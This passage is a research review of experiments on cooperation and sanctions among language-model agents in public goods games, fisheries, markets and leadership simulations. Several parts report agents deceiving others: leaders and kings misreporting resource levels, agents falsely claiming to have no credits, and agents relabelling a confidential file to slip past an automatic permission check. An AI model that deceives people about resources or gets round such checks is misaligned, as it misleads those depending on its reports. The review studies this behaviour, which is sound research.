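Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave language model agents the same choice Gürerk had given people. In every round of their seven-agent game, each agent joined a group with sanctions or one without, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to that group's pot. Members of the group with sanctions could then spend tokens to punish or reward each other. Each token spent on punishment took three from the target, and each token spent on a reward gave the target one. The table counts an agent as free-riding in any round where it contributed five tokens or fewer.

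| Model | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | Near 0% (final rounds) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% |
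| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% |

Llama-3.3-70B contributed as much as people do, but it reached that level mostly by rewarding other agents. Every model rewarded more than it punished, and the chat models (the four below the human figures) did so most strongly.

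Rewards can deter free-riding if agents withhold them from free-riders. Suppose each agent in a group of seven gives three tokens to every other agent that contributed and none to any that didn't. A lone free-rider then misses out on 18 tokens, the same amount it would lose if the other six each spent one token to punish it. However, agents have to give rewards every round, while a threat of punishment requires no spending as long as everyone contributes. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt that the models understood deterrence, and suggest that they may simply have preferred friendly acts.

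The chat models may also have punished so little because they had no free-riders to punish, as none of their agents contributed five tokens or fewer. The low ratios are therefore weak evidence that these models would tolerate a free-rider.

The punishment that did occur was costly. Without punishment, an agent's average payoff in this game is 40 tokens plus 0.6 for every token contributed, because rewards only move tokens from one agent to another. GPT-4o's agents earned 48.1 tokens a round, almost exactly what this predicts. Llama's agents contributed five tokens more and should have earned 51.2, but they earned 46.8. They lost the other 4.4 to punishment, which destroys four tokens for each one spent. Llama's agents therefore cooperated the most but earned less than GPT-4o's, which didn't punish. With five runs each and large swings between Llama's runs, that ranking could be due to chance.

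The reasoning model o1-mini mostly joined the group without sanctions. One of its agents explained that nothing there could enforce cooperation, so it would do best to contribute nothing. People, by contrast, moved toward the group with sanctions. Optional membership is therefore a problem for peer punishment, because the agents that most need deterring can leave.

### The same game with and without punishment

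Agents chose their own group in that experiment, so it can't show whether the power to punish raises contributions. Agents that joined the group with sanctions may have been more inclined to contribute anyway. Two studies from 2026 avoid this problem by running the same game with and without punishment.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) used a test suite called SILICA on models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Four agents played the standard game and could each spend up to 10 points on punishing each of the others, at the usual one-to-three rate. The option to punish lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison. The largest drop was 53% of the 20-point endowment.

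For the median model, these agents punished in 97% of runs and spent an average of 2.5 points per agent per round. Punishment at that level also removes 7.5 points per agent from the targets, so the average agent loses 10 points a round in total, while full cooperation adds only 12.

The models that spent the most on punishment also had the largest drops in contributions. The rank correlation across 11 models was −0.84, where −1 would mean that ranking the models by punishment spending and by size of drop gave the same order. Punishment may have reduced contributions, or agents may have punished more because contributions were already falling. Two models never punished, and their contributions didn't change. This is little evidence against punishment, because both models seem to follow a fixed rule whatever happens. When punishment wasn't available, one contributed half its points in every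 run and the other contributed all of them.

Part of the contrast with people comes from how much each group contributes without punishment. Human contributions collapse without it, so punishment can raise them a lot. Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 contributed at least 97% of their points by the last round without punishment, so adding the option could do little except lower contributions.

That explanation doesn't apply to Teo, whose agents contributed between 8 and 16 of their 20 tokens without punishment. Teo ran the standard game with six sizes of one model family, Qwen 2.5. The last column of the table shows how much more punishment an agent received for each extra token it contributed. A positive number means the agents punished contributors more than free-riders.

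| Model size (billions of parameters) | Last-round contribution, no punishment | Last-round contribution, punishment | Extra punishment per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

Contributions fell at all six model sizes. At three of those sizes, the most generous agents received the most punishment, and only the largest model clearly targeted low contributors.

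Revenge doesn't explain why agents punished high contributors. The amount of punishment an agent received in one round was almost unrelated to the amount it gave in the next. With the 1.5 and 14 billion parameter models, agents singled out high contributors in the first round, before any agent had been punished. With the 7 billion parameter model, agents began by punishing low contributors and later switched to high contributors. Teo treats the targeting results as provisional because they also changed with the wording of the prompt. The program counted any answer it couldn't read as zero punishment, so agents may have tried to punish more than was recorded.

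Teo also tried calling the penalty a "deduction", a "fee", "points" or a "punishment" with four of the six model sizes. Only one of the 16 combinations led to higher contributions than the game without punishment. The 7 billion parameter model contributed 16.0 tokens when the prompt called the penalty a fee, compared with 15.6 without punishment.

### Sanctions in a market

Peer punishment also did badly in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, which compared eight arrangements in an 18-agent market. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V3 and traded for 200 rounds, while up to 16 programmed cheats joined in stages. When agents could pay to punish each other, honest agents earned an average of 685 units of utility, the worst result of the eight. With communication alone, they earned 1,209. An automatic enforcer modelled on the governance graph from the Cournot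 experiment raised that to 1,288, and a mediator did best.

The researchers blame second-order free-riding, in which agents leave the punishing to others. That can explain why punishment didn't help, but not why it did so much harm. If no agent had punished, the market should have worked about as well as it did with communication alone. Instead, honest agents earned 41% less in the first 50 rounds, before any cheats had arrived. Honest traders may have punished each other, or the threat of anonymous penalties may have discouraged them from trading. The researchers ran each arrangement only once, so the ranking is tentative.

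Agents in that market did better when they could cut their links to cheats and ask for links to better partners. An honest agent earned 1,352 under this rule. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025) reports a similar result in a public goods game with GPT-4o agents, where contributions rose when agents could gossip about each other and vote to exclude somebody for a round. In one version, the vote added nothing to the effect of gossip until the prompts asked agents to think about their long-term earnings.

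Exclusion is still a sanction by peers, and it costs a voter much less than paying to destroy a free-rider's tokens. This is consistent with the donor game, where Claude's agents built cooperation while almost never paying to punish. These results support Ostrom's view that members can enforce a norm themselves, as long as doing so costs them little.

### Agents that do punish

Other experiments show that language model agents can keep up costly punishment, at least when instructed to. The standard answer to second-order free-riding is what the political scientist Robert Axelrod called a metanorm, under which members also punish anyone who fails to punish. At the usual rate, an agent that fails to punish saves one token but loses three if just one other member spends a token punishing it.

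Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, tested this with the diner's dilemma. Eight agents running on Llama-3-70B eat out in two groups of four and split each bill equally, so an agent that orders the expensive meal passes most of the extra cost to the others. The prompts assign each agent one of four strategies:

- a punisher always orders the cheap meal and punishes those who don't;
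- a moralist does the same and also punishes agents that fail to punish;
- an easy-going cooperator orders the cheap meal and never punishes;
- a reluctant cooperator orders the expensive meal until somebody punishes it, then orders the cheap one for good.

After each meal, an agent may copy the strategy of an agent with a higher payoff, using the same formula that Gupta and colleagues used for their rule-based agents. When the model chose the size of the penalties, the reluctant cooperators took over, in one simulation after only two meals. When a punishment reduced the target's payoff by three or six times as much as the punisher's, punishers and moralists displaced the reluctant cooperators in all four simulations.

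The prompts guaranteed much of this result, because they told agents to punish and told the reluctant ones to start cooperating after one punishment. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues call the study preliminary, and they ran each setting once. The study does suggest that an owner could build an agent that reliably punishes free-riders. But an owner whose returns fall when its agent punishes would rather deploy an easy-going cooperator, unless enough other owners deploy moralists.

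*Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami, 2024) leaves the decision to punish more open. Seven GPT-4 agents take a test worth about 50 points and can cheat to gain 30 more. All the agents then learn who cheated and take turns discussing it. During the discussion, an agent can give up 20 points to take 90 from another, so cheating lowers an agent's expected score once the chance of a single punishment exceeds one in three. Each agent's prompt sets its boldness and vengefulness on a scale from 1 to 7.

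Agents punished most when the prompts made them both very bold and very vengeful, but the results varied widely across those ten runs. In two runs, the agents kept each other in check and nobody punished anyone. In another two, a cheat retaliated against an honest agent that had punished another cheat. In two more, almost everyone cheated, and the others punished agents that had punished cheating because they judged that those agents were disrupting order.

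Horiguchi and colleagues present this as evidence that metanorms can arise from discussion, including norms for punishing those who fail to punish. But the runs they describe in detail mostly show agents punishing the punishers, which is also a kind of metanorm but protects cheating.

Results were better when successful agents multiplied. Over 40 generations, punishment first increased and then stabilized, and moderately vengeful agents eliminated the cheats that appeared. In another version, short written descriptions of personality replaced the numbers. Cheats quickly disappeared in two of the five trials, but cheating stayed common in another. Whether punishment supports honesty seems to depend heavily on the personalities a population starts with.

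### Why punishment might fail

Punishing the wrong agents may explain some of the failures in the public goods game, since contributing becomes even less worthwhile if it attracts punishment. This fits three of Teo's six model sizes, but the largest model targeted low contributors and gained nothing from it. If Teo's figure of −0.25 counts punishment points, each of which removes three tokens, an agent that held back one token gained 0.6 tokens and lost 0.75 on average. That should have been just enough to make contributing worthwhile. Punishment may still have failed because, as Teo found, the agents hardly adjusted their play from round to round.

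Another possibility is that training has made models reluctant to harm others. That would explain why they preferred rewards, and why agents that wrote their own rules in *Internal vs. External* never proposed peer punishment in 30 attempts. But a general reluctance would not easily explain why the small models in SILICA punished in nearly every run. It also doesn't fit GPT-4o's behavior across two experiments. GPT-4o almost never punished in the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, but without an assigned personality it punished every time in one by Cross and colleagues. There, it saw a player keep all of a $10 endowment and give nothing to a partner, and as an outsider it could pay $2 to take $6 from the selfish player, the same one-to-three rate. *Outraged AI* (2025) also reports that models punishing unfairness as outsiders gave more weight to emotion than to cost.

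Among Cross's agents with assigned personalities, 65% punished if a later partner would find out and 49% if nobody would. Later partners trusted punishers more, sending them about $5.00, compared with $4.10 for non-punishers, and the experimenters tripled these amounts. But punishers also returned a larger share. Going by the averages, both kinds of agent kept about $6.75, so punishers did not recover the $2 they had spent on punishing.

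Models might also be reproducing the results of experiments described in their training data. Anagnou and Salge point out that the prompts used by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues name the public goods game, so a model would probably recognise it. But a model that copied the human results would contribute more when punishment was available, and one that copied the textbook prediction for selfish players would neither contribute nor punish. Most of the models in these studies fit neither pattern. Teo's prompts don't name the game, and when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues retold theirs as a story, Llama-3.3-70B still cooperated and o1-mini still defected. Bin Tareaf found that a model's ability to name a game did not predict how it played. Memorisation may affect particular choices, but it does not explain well why punishment failed.

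The age and size of the models are harder to dismiss. Bin Tareaf and Teo tested no model larger than 32 billion parameters, and none of the experiments on costly punishment described here used a leading model from 2026. Better models would probably aim their punishment better, as Teo's largest model did. But they might also punish less, making second-order free-riding worse. When names change every round and punishment is anonymous, a selfish agent that reasons well will see that it gains almost nothing by punishing.

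An experiment could separate these explanations by taking the choice of target away from the agents. Groups of the same model would play under four conditions: no punishment, punishment chosen by the agents, punishment by a program that spends the same total amount but always targets the lowest contributor, and punishment by the same program with targets picked at random. The random condition would show how much of the damage comes simply from losing tokens. If contributions rose only when the program targeted the lowest contributor, the problem would be whom the agents choose to punish. If contributions didn't rise even then, the problem would be that the agents don't respond to penalties, and an outside enforcer imposing the same fines would fail too.

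Researchers could test for reluctance by putting a scripted free-rider in each group and measuring how much the agents spend on punishing it, with and without an instruction to enforce the norm. They could test for memorisation by disguising the game and weakening punishment, so that each token an agent spends takes only half a token from the free-rider. Punishment should then fall if agents work out the consequences, but not if they are repeating a familiar experiment. Running both tests on small and current models would show whether capability matters.

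The program that fines the lowest contributor is a simple central enforcer, so this experiment would also compare central enforcement with peer punishment at equal cost. The market study compared the two, but its enforcer followed fixed rules and could suspend a trader, while the traders themselves could only pay to inflict losses on each other.

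## Whether agents can pass rules that bind themselves

If members are bad at punishing each other, they could instead vote for penalties and have a program impose them. The agents Gupta and colleagues tested voted only on non-binding norms, but Rehm's simulated fishery, GovSim-SelfGovern, enforces whatever rules the agents pass.

### From proposal to law

The lake works as it did in the original fishery, with five agents and up to 12 rounds, but each agent also needs seven tons of fish per round to survive. An agent that catches less draws on its savings, and once those run out, it starves and leaves the game permanently.

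After each harvest, the agents discuss what to do, and each may propose one law, written as a short Python program. A law can set catch limits, change the penalty for exceeding them, tax agents, pay agents from a common treasury, or remove agents from the group. It can't create fish, set an agent's limit below what that agent needs to live, or remove every agent.

The simulation then tests the proposal in a sandbox, a copy of the game that doesn't affect the real one. If the law fails the test, its author sees the error and gets two chances to fix it. If it passes the test, the agents vote after seeing a one-sentence summary and a list of what the law would change immediately. A law that wins a majority runs automatically every round until the agents amend or repeal it.

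If the agents limit each catch to seven tons, the program by default takes back anything an agent catches above that, so breaking the law gains the agent nothing. The agents make the rules, but none of them has to notice a breach, judge it or pay to punish it, because the program does this for them.

### Plenty and scarcity

Rehm tested eight models from four companies and ran each one five times in each condition. In the comparison groups, the agents could talk but not pass laws. The table shows how often a group lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving.

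| Lake | Final capacity (tons) | Sustainable catch at that size | Needed by five agents | Survival without laws | Survival with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ample | 100 | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Tight | 65 | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too small | 56 | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

The two smaller lakes also start at 100 tons and shrink over the first few rounds. In the tight lake, five agents can survive if they save enough of the early surplus. The smallest lake can eventually feed only four. Agents that a law removes don't count as starved, so a group that expels four of its five members can still count as a success.

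Laws seem to have helped when fish were plentiful, but the evidence is weak. The p-value for that comparison is .035, which rises to .211 after correcting for the six comparisons Rehm made. Much of the gain also came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which never survived without laws but survived in four of five runs with them. Across the other seven models, survival rose from 60% to 74%, although Mistral Small 4 did worse with laws.

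Even if the gain is real, it may come from announcing a catch limit rather than from enforcing it. Rehm could have separated the two effects by adding groups that voted on the same laws but had no program to enforce them.

### Voting on who has to leave

When the lake can't feed everyone, the agents have to live on savings or reduce their number. They often proposed removing members but rarely approved these proposals. The table covers the 2,171 laws that agents proposed across the three lakes and put to a majority vote. It leaves out a few miscellaneous laws.

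| Type of law | Share of proposals | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limit | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare payments | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Removal, with the victim named on the ballot | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Removal, with nobody named on the ballot | 4.5% | 7.1% |

If a law removes members only under a condition that doesn't yet hold, such as a very low fish stock, the sandbox has no removal to report, so the ballot names nobody.

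Self-interest explains part of the resistance. In the smallest lake, agents voted for laws that would expel them only 6% of the time. But agents who would have been spared voted for those laws only 18% of the time, even though they stood to gain. Many proposals were harsher than necessary. Of the 118 in that lake that named agents to expel, 91 would have expelled at least two at once, and only one of those 91 passed.

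To test whether the ballot itself made the difference, Rehm took a law from one of the runs and asked all eight models to vote on edited versions of it. The law restricts fishing when the stock is low and removes any agent that can't get its seven tons. In one version, the removal happened at once and the ballot named the agent to be removed. In another, the agent would be removed only if the stock later fell to 10 tons. The immediate version won 8.3% of votes and the deferred version 54.7%. When Rehm rewrote the law to protect the struggling agent instead, the immediate version won 60.1% and the deferred version 63.0%. The agents therefore objected strongly to immediate removal but only slightly to deferred removal.

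The two removal laws differ both in when the removal happens and in whether the ballot names the victim. A follow-up experiment separated these.

| Removal | Victim named | Victim not named |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 9.3% | 15.0% |
| Deferred | 33.0% | 55.0% |

The timing of a removal affected support more than whether the victim was named. Naming mainly reduced the victim's own support, which fell from 54% to 15% for deferred removals, while other voters' support fell only from 56% to 51%.

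Ghoroghi cites James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's argument that people who disagree about particular outcomes may still agree on rules if they are unsure of their own future position. This fits the effect of naming the voter, but it can't explain why deferral raised support so much when the ballot named someone else. Support for removing a named peer was 15% if the removal was immediate and 51% if it was deferred. Voters may have hoped that the crisis would never come. Two-thirds of those who saw a summary of the deferred law mentioned the removal in their reasons, so they had not simply missed it. When voters saw the full program instead, support fell for both versions, but the gap remained wide, at 4% for immediate removal and 35% for deferred removal.

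A group may therefore find it easier to agree on harsh penalties before anyone has incurred one. But the penalty may then come too late. In the smallest lake, all seven groups that first removed a member by round three survived without starvation, compared with one of the six that waited until round seven or later. These numbers are small, and groups that were already doing well may have found it easier to act early.

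The votes also depended heavily on the agents' instructions. In a separate test, Rehm asked agents to vote on a law that removed one named agent from a lake too small for five. Without extra instructions, 34% of agents voted for their own removal. This rose to 91% when a note praised sacrifice for the community and fell to 2.5% when a note told agents to put their own survival first. Averaged over all levels of scarcity, the survival note also raised support for removing another agent from 50% to 63%. When agents have different owners, each owner can write such a note. Agents told to put themselves first might then readily vote each other out but be reluctant to accept any law that could remove them.

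### Changing the vote, the reasoning or the supply

Because majority votes blocked nearly all removals, Rehm did another 40 runs on the smallest lake in which a single agent could enact any valid law without a vote. Survival was 15.0%, compared with 2.5% under majority rule, but the difference could be due to chance (p = .062). All six successful runs came from two of the eight models.

The vote was therefore not the only obstacle. The single ruler enacted every removal law that anyone proposed, and the sandbox prevented any law from removing the ruler. But groups with a single ruler passed slightly fewer laws than groups under majority rule, about 3.3 per run instead of 3.7. Rehm points out that the test does not separate the effect of concentrated power from the effect of passing fewer laws.

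Two other changes each raised survival more, to 27.5%. One was having the agents reason at length before proposing and voting, and the other was starting the treasury with 100 tons. Both gains were statistically significant before correction for multiple comparisons. With extended reasoning, the agents passed 62% of proposals instead of 24%, and all 11 successful groups had expelled members. With the 100-ton treasury, however, ten of the 11 successful groups kept all five members alive by voting to share out the reserve.

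The extra fish removed much of the conflict that enforcement had to settle, so the treasury result is not really a success for enforcement. It does show that agents can agree on binding rules for sharing when nobody has to leave. Even so, nearly three-quarters of the groups failed in both conditions.

### Rules that nobody carries out

In other experiments, agents also write rules, but no program applies them. *Internal vs. External* compares rules that agents wrote for themselves with rules that an outside search found. In its public goods game, six agents running on GPT-OSS-120B each received 10 tokens a round for 40 rounds. The multiplier was 1.5, and agents could punish each other at the usual one-to-three rate. Every ten rounds, an overseer removed the poorest agent.

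The self-governing groups started with no rules. Every ten rounds, each agent could propose up to two amendments, and the group adopted those that won a majority. In the outside search, a language model repeatedly rewrote sets of rules, tested them in the game and kept the ones that scored best. The highest-scoring set then applied unchanged in every run.

The score combines wealth, survival and conflict. Wealth is measured against what agents would earn if everyone contributed everything. In this game, survival and conflict were the same in every run, so the scores differ only in wealth. The researchers also lowered the multiplier without repeating the search.

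| Multiplier | No rules | Rules by vote | Rules from outside search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The outside rules did best in the standard game and worst when the multiplier was 0.75. With that multiplier, six agents that each contribute 10 tokens get back only 7.5 each, but the rules still required them to contribute everything. The self-governing agents knew the current multiplier and could adapt. This supports Ostrom's view that the people who live under a rule are well placed to fit it to local conditions. However, an outside authority could have avoided much of the loss by repeating its search when the game changed. The search also had an advantage in the standard game because it had the scoring formula and instructions to maximise the score, while the agents were only asked to improve outcomes.

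The rules from the search told agents to spend one token on punishing anyone who had contributed less than 10. The paper attributes much of the rules' success to this instruction. But agents spent nothing on punishment in any run of the public goods game, so the rules probably succeeded mainly because they also told agents to contribute everything. The threat of punishment was at most a secondary cause.

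None of the 30 self-governing groups, which also included groups in a trading game and a grid world, proposed peer punishment. The researchers conclude that self-governing groups are reluctant to pass sanctions against their own members. The ten trading groups are weak evidence for this, because their game had no action for punishing anyone. Yet 29 of the 30 groups adopted some kind of penalty. They left it to the simulation or its overseer to apply, for example by writing that missing contributions would be deducted "automatically", but nothing in the simulation applied these penalties. The agents seem to have been willing to accept penalties as long as somebody else imposed them, much as a second-order free-rider would be.

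Agents can also pass many rules and still break them. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) placed ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days and let them vote on proposals, which needed 70% approval. Some proposals changed the town directly, but articles of its constitution were only text. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 added 32 articles, cast 98% of their votes in favour, and committed no violence, theft or arson. But their town had the most confirmed cases of deception, although its rules banned it. In 18 of these cases, an agent asked others for credits and falsely claimed to have none left. Akkil and colleagues treat compliance with the articles separately from the number passed.

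### A program as the enforcer

The agents in Rehm's fishery govern themselves in that they write and approve the laws. But the program that carries out those laws is a central enforcer, because it imposes penalties that the agents can't refuse. The arrangement is close to Hardin's "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". It follows Ostrom in having the agents make their own rules and Hobbes in having something force them to comply. It also avoids the second-order free-rider problem.

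Whether a group needs such a program depends partly on how much its members lose by obeying the rules. In the Cournot market that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran, competing cost a firm about a fifth of its profit. Automatic fines were much more effective there than a written ban on collusion, which had little effect.

Written rules worked much better in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026). An agent handled a confidential file for one organisation and could earn more by passing it to a specialist at another. The rules forbade this without approval. With no rule, agents broke confidentiality in 46 of 384 runs. A short written rule reduced that to 27, and a detailed one reduced it to zero. Agents lost little by obeying, because an agent that asked for approval could still use the outside specialist and earn 9 points instead of 10.

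An automatic check can be worse than a good written rule if it checks the wrong thing. One of the programs that Abdullah X tested checked only the file's current label. Some agents relabelled the file and then sent it, which led to 22 violations. A program that checked the file's original permissions blocked every attempt, in 51 runs. Agents given the detailed rule never tried to send the file.

Another weakness of automatic laws is that the program runs their code as written, even when the author meant something else. In Rehm's experiment, the description of one law said a "fair lottery" would choose which members stayed, but its code ranked them by time in the game. It passed by three votes to two and removed four agents, including its author. Another law was supposed to pay poor agents from the treasury, but its author forgot to deduct the money. The sandbox test didn't reveal the mistake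 because nobody was poor enough to trigger a payment, and the simulation later cancelled every payment due under the law. A third law passed unanimously after a preview showed all five agents staying, then expelled four of them two rounds later.

A human official might have noticed that these laws did not do what the agents had voted for. The agents can repeal a faulty law only after it takes effect, and by then any expelled members have lost their votes. Testing each law in several scenarios, including a bad harvest, would catch some of these errors before the vote.

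The agents in the fishery also never chose the enforcer. Rehm wrote the program, decided which laws it would accept and ran it honestly. Agents with different owners would have to agree on who runs such a program. In a rebuilt version of the simulated town, *Guardrails Between Agents* found that a program run by one of three organisations protected the other two only as long as that organisation was honest.

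## What happens when one agent is put in charge

Two studies from 2026 put one member of a group of language model agents in charge, with seemingly opposite results. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fishing groups lasted more than twice as long with an elected leader as with none. Borah found that a shared fund usually collapsed once one agent had more power than the rest. The two kinds of leader had very different powers, and neither could penalise overuse.

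### An elected leader on the lake

Faulkner and colleagues added elections to the fishery that Piatti and colleagues built. In the standard version, called AgentElect, eight agents share the lake for six months. Each can still ask for anything from 0 to 100 tons a month, but the remaining fish now multiply by a random number between 1 and 3. Four agents are candidates and the other four are voters. Each month, every candidate writes an agenda with its principles, fishing quotas and plan for enforcing them. The voters read the agendas and cast one vote each, and the candidate with the most votes leads for that month.

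The candidates' prompts give them personalities based on social value orientation, a psychological measure, expressed as an angle, of how people weigh their own results against other people's. An agent at 0 degrees cares only about itself, one at 45 degrees cares equally about itself and others, and one at 90 degrees cares only about others. An agent with a negative angle wants others to do badly. The study's four types, from lowest angle to highest, are competitive, individualistic, prosocial and altruistic.

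After the harvest, only the leader sees the true catches and the remaining stock. It writes a report for the others and opens the discussion. The prompts asked agents to be honest in half the runs and allowed them to conceal and manipulate information in the other half. In one run where manipulation was allowed, the agents tried to take 144 tons from a lake that held 100, and a competitive leader reported that 56 tons were left.

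The comparison groups had either no leader or one leader for the whole run. Faulkner and colleagues report that elected leadership raised the total catch by 55.4% and survival time by 128.6% compared with no leader. Averaging the paper's detailed results with equal weight gives smaller gains of about 43% and 58%. The table shows these averages, which cover three models, two group sizes and both honesty instructions.

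| Leadership | Months survived (of 6) | Total catch (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| No leader | 3.0 | 120 |
| Elected leader | 4.7 | 172 |
| Fixed leader, prosocial | 5.5 | 188 |
| Fixed leader, altruistic | 5.3 | 170 |
| Fixed leader, individualistic | 2.6 | 141 |
| Fixed leader, competitive | 1.1 | 101 |

The benefit of electing a leader varied a lot between models. Without a leader, groups of 20 GPT-4.1 agents emptied the lake in the first month, but with an elected leader and honest prompts they lasted 5.6 months. Gemini 2.5 Flash groups with honest prompts already lasted 5.9 months without a leader. Electing one didn't make them last longer, but it raised their catch from 114 to 213 tons, probably because the agents had been fishing too cautiously or too unevenly.

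The leader's personality mattered more than whether the leader was elected. Groups with a fixed prosocial leader lasted longer than the average group with an elected leader in all eight combinations of model, group size and honesty instruction, while groups with a fixed competitive leader nearly always depleted the lake in the first month. Elections seem to help mainly by keeping bad candidates out of office. In groups with one candidate of each type, the prosocial and altruistic candidates together usually won three or four of the four votes, and the competitive candidate often got none. Individualistic candidates were sometimes serious contenders among Gemini agents, particularly when the prompts allowed deception.

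The voters had an easy choice, though, because selfish candidates often announced their selfishness. One individualistic agenda promised to "create divisions among the other fishermen", and a competitive candidate wrote that its main focus was its own income, even though it was allowed to deceive. An agent working for a selfish owner would probably hide its selfishness. Voters would then have to judge leaders by results, and they would depend on the leader's own report for the latest results.

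The comparison with leaderless groups has another weakness. Losing candidates keep fishing, so an elected group has four agents with special personalities, while a leaderless group has none. In the groups that leaned altruistic, three of the eight agents were instructed to care about others, which could have preserved the fish whoever led. The fixed prosocial leader is a fairer test because only one agent differs from the leaderless group, and groups with that leader still lasted about two and a half months longer.

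The agendas included promises of fines, smaller quotas and suspensions, but the program imposed none of them. In the mixed GPT-4o groups with honest prompts, competitive candidates caught about 11.5 tons a month and prosocial ones 4.7, while an equal share of the sustainable catch was about 6. The leader could only argue with those who took more than an equal share. Faulkner and colleagues leave enforcing the group's rules to future work.

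### Bosses and kings

Borah's simulation, SovSim, adapts a laboratory experiment with human participants from *Bosses and Kings* (Cox, Ostrom and Walker, 2011). Four people share a fund of $120. Each person keeps $1 of every $3 they take out, and all four split whatever remains in the fund. In the basic game, everyone chooses at once and can take up to $30. In the second version, a "boss" chooses last, after seeing what the others took, but has the same $30 limit. In the third, a "king" chooses last and can take everything that is left.

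Each group played only once. Groups with a boss earned about as much as groups of equals, while groups with a king earned significantly less. Cox and colleagues also ran a public goods version, in which both bosses and kings lowered earnings.

Borah changed the common-pool game to last up to 12 rounds. The money left in the fund doubles after each round, up to $120, and the game ends if less than $12 is left. A fourth version lets the king announce how much the fund holds before the others choose, and the king may lie. The table shows how many runs out of five lasted all 12 rounds.

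| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who may misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-4.1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

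For the six models in the main comparison (the top six rows), survival fell by an average of 53% with a boss, 77% with a king and 87% with a king who could misreport. Across all eleven models, the fall with a boss was only 35%, and the other two figures barely changed. Moving last was therefore harmless for about half the models, but unlimited access to the fund sharply reduced survival for most of them.

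Across all eleven models, the larger the share of the remaining money a leader took, the sooner the fund collapsed (r = −0.86). Much of this correlation follows from the rules of the game, because a leader who takes everything ends the game immediately. The agents' written reasoning is more informative about why they failed.

Some kings didn't look ahead. In one run, the others left GPT-4o-mini's king $78. It took $72, which earned it $25.50 and ended the game. Taking $18 would have been better even for a completely selfish king, because it would have earned $21, the fund would have recovered to $120, and the king could have done the same in the next round.

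In other runs, the subordinates gave up restraint because they expected the king to take whatever they left. Several o3 agents took the maximum of $30 for this reason. Hobbes expected a common power to assure people that others would not exploit their restraint, but this king removed that assurance.

GPT-4o was one of two models whose fund always survived under a king. Its king usually took about $15 to $20 a round, and in one run it took nothing at first to encourage the others to hold back. It took about $75 in the last round, when there were no later rounds to save for. Gemini's fund also survived, but its subordinates took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount in every round, and the king made up for it by taking less.

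Borah may have misread the human data in concluding that GPT-4o's king behaved most like a human one. GPT-4o's king took $17.40 in the first round, which Borah compares with an average of $18.16 for human kings. But the chart by Cox and colleagues shows $30 minus what the king took, so the $18.16 may be the amount taken beyond the first $30. If so, human kings took about $48 on average, and GPT-4o was much more restrained than they were.

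Kings who could misreport the fund's size did so in 94% of rounds in the main comparison, usually by understating it so the others would take less. This gave the king a larger share, but the fund did not collapse significantly sooner than under an honest king (p = 0.34).

### Leading, owning and enforcing

An agent "in charge" can be a leader, an owner or an enforcer. A leader proposes a plan and persuades others to follow it. An owner controls the resource and decides who may use it. An enforcer penalises members who break a rule. A single agent could do all three, but the central agents in the experiments had different parts of these roles.

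| Central agent | Can propose a plan | Special claim on the resource | Others can replace it | Can penalise overuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elected leader | Yes | No | Yes, every month | No |
| Fixed leader | Yes | No | No | No |
| Boss | No | Moves last | No | No |
| King | No | Moves last and can take everything left | No | No |

The elected leader could suggest a quota, which may be most of what agents need when they overfish because they can't work out the safe catch. The king couldn't, because SovSim has no discussion. At most, it could announce a figure for the fund. A full owner could exclude everyone else and so keep the benefit of its own restraint, but the king couldn't stop the others from taking money before its turn.

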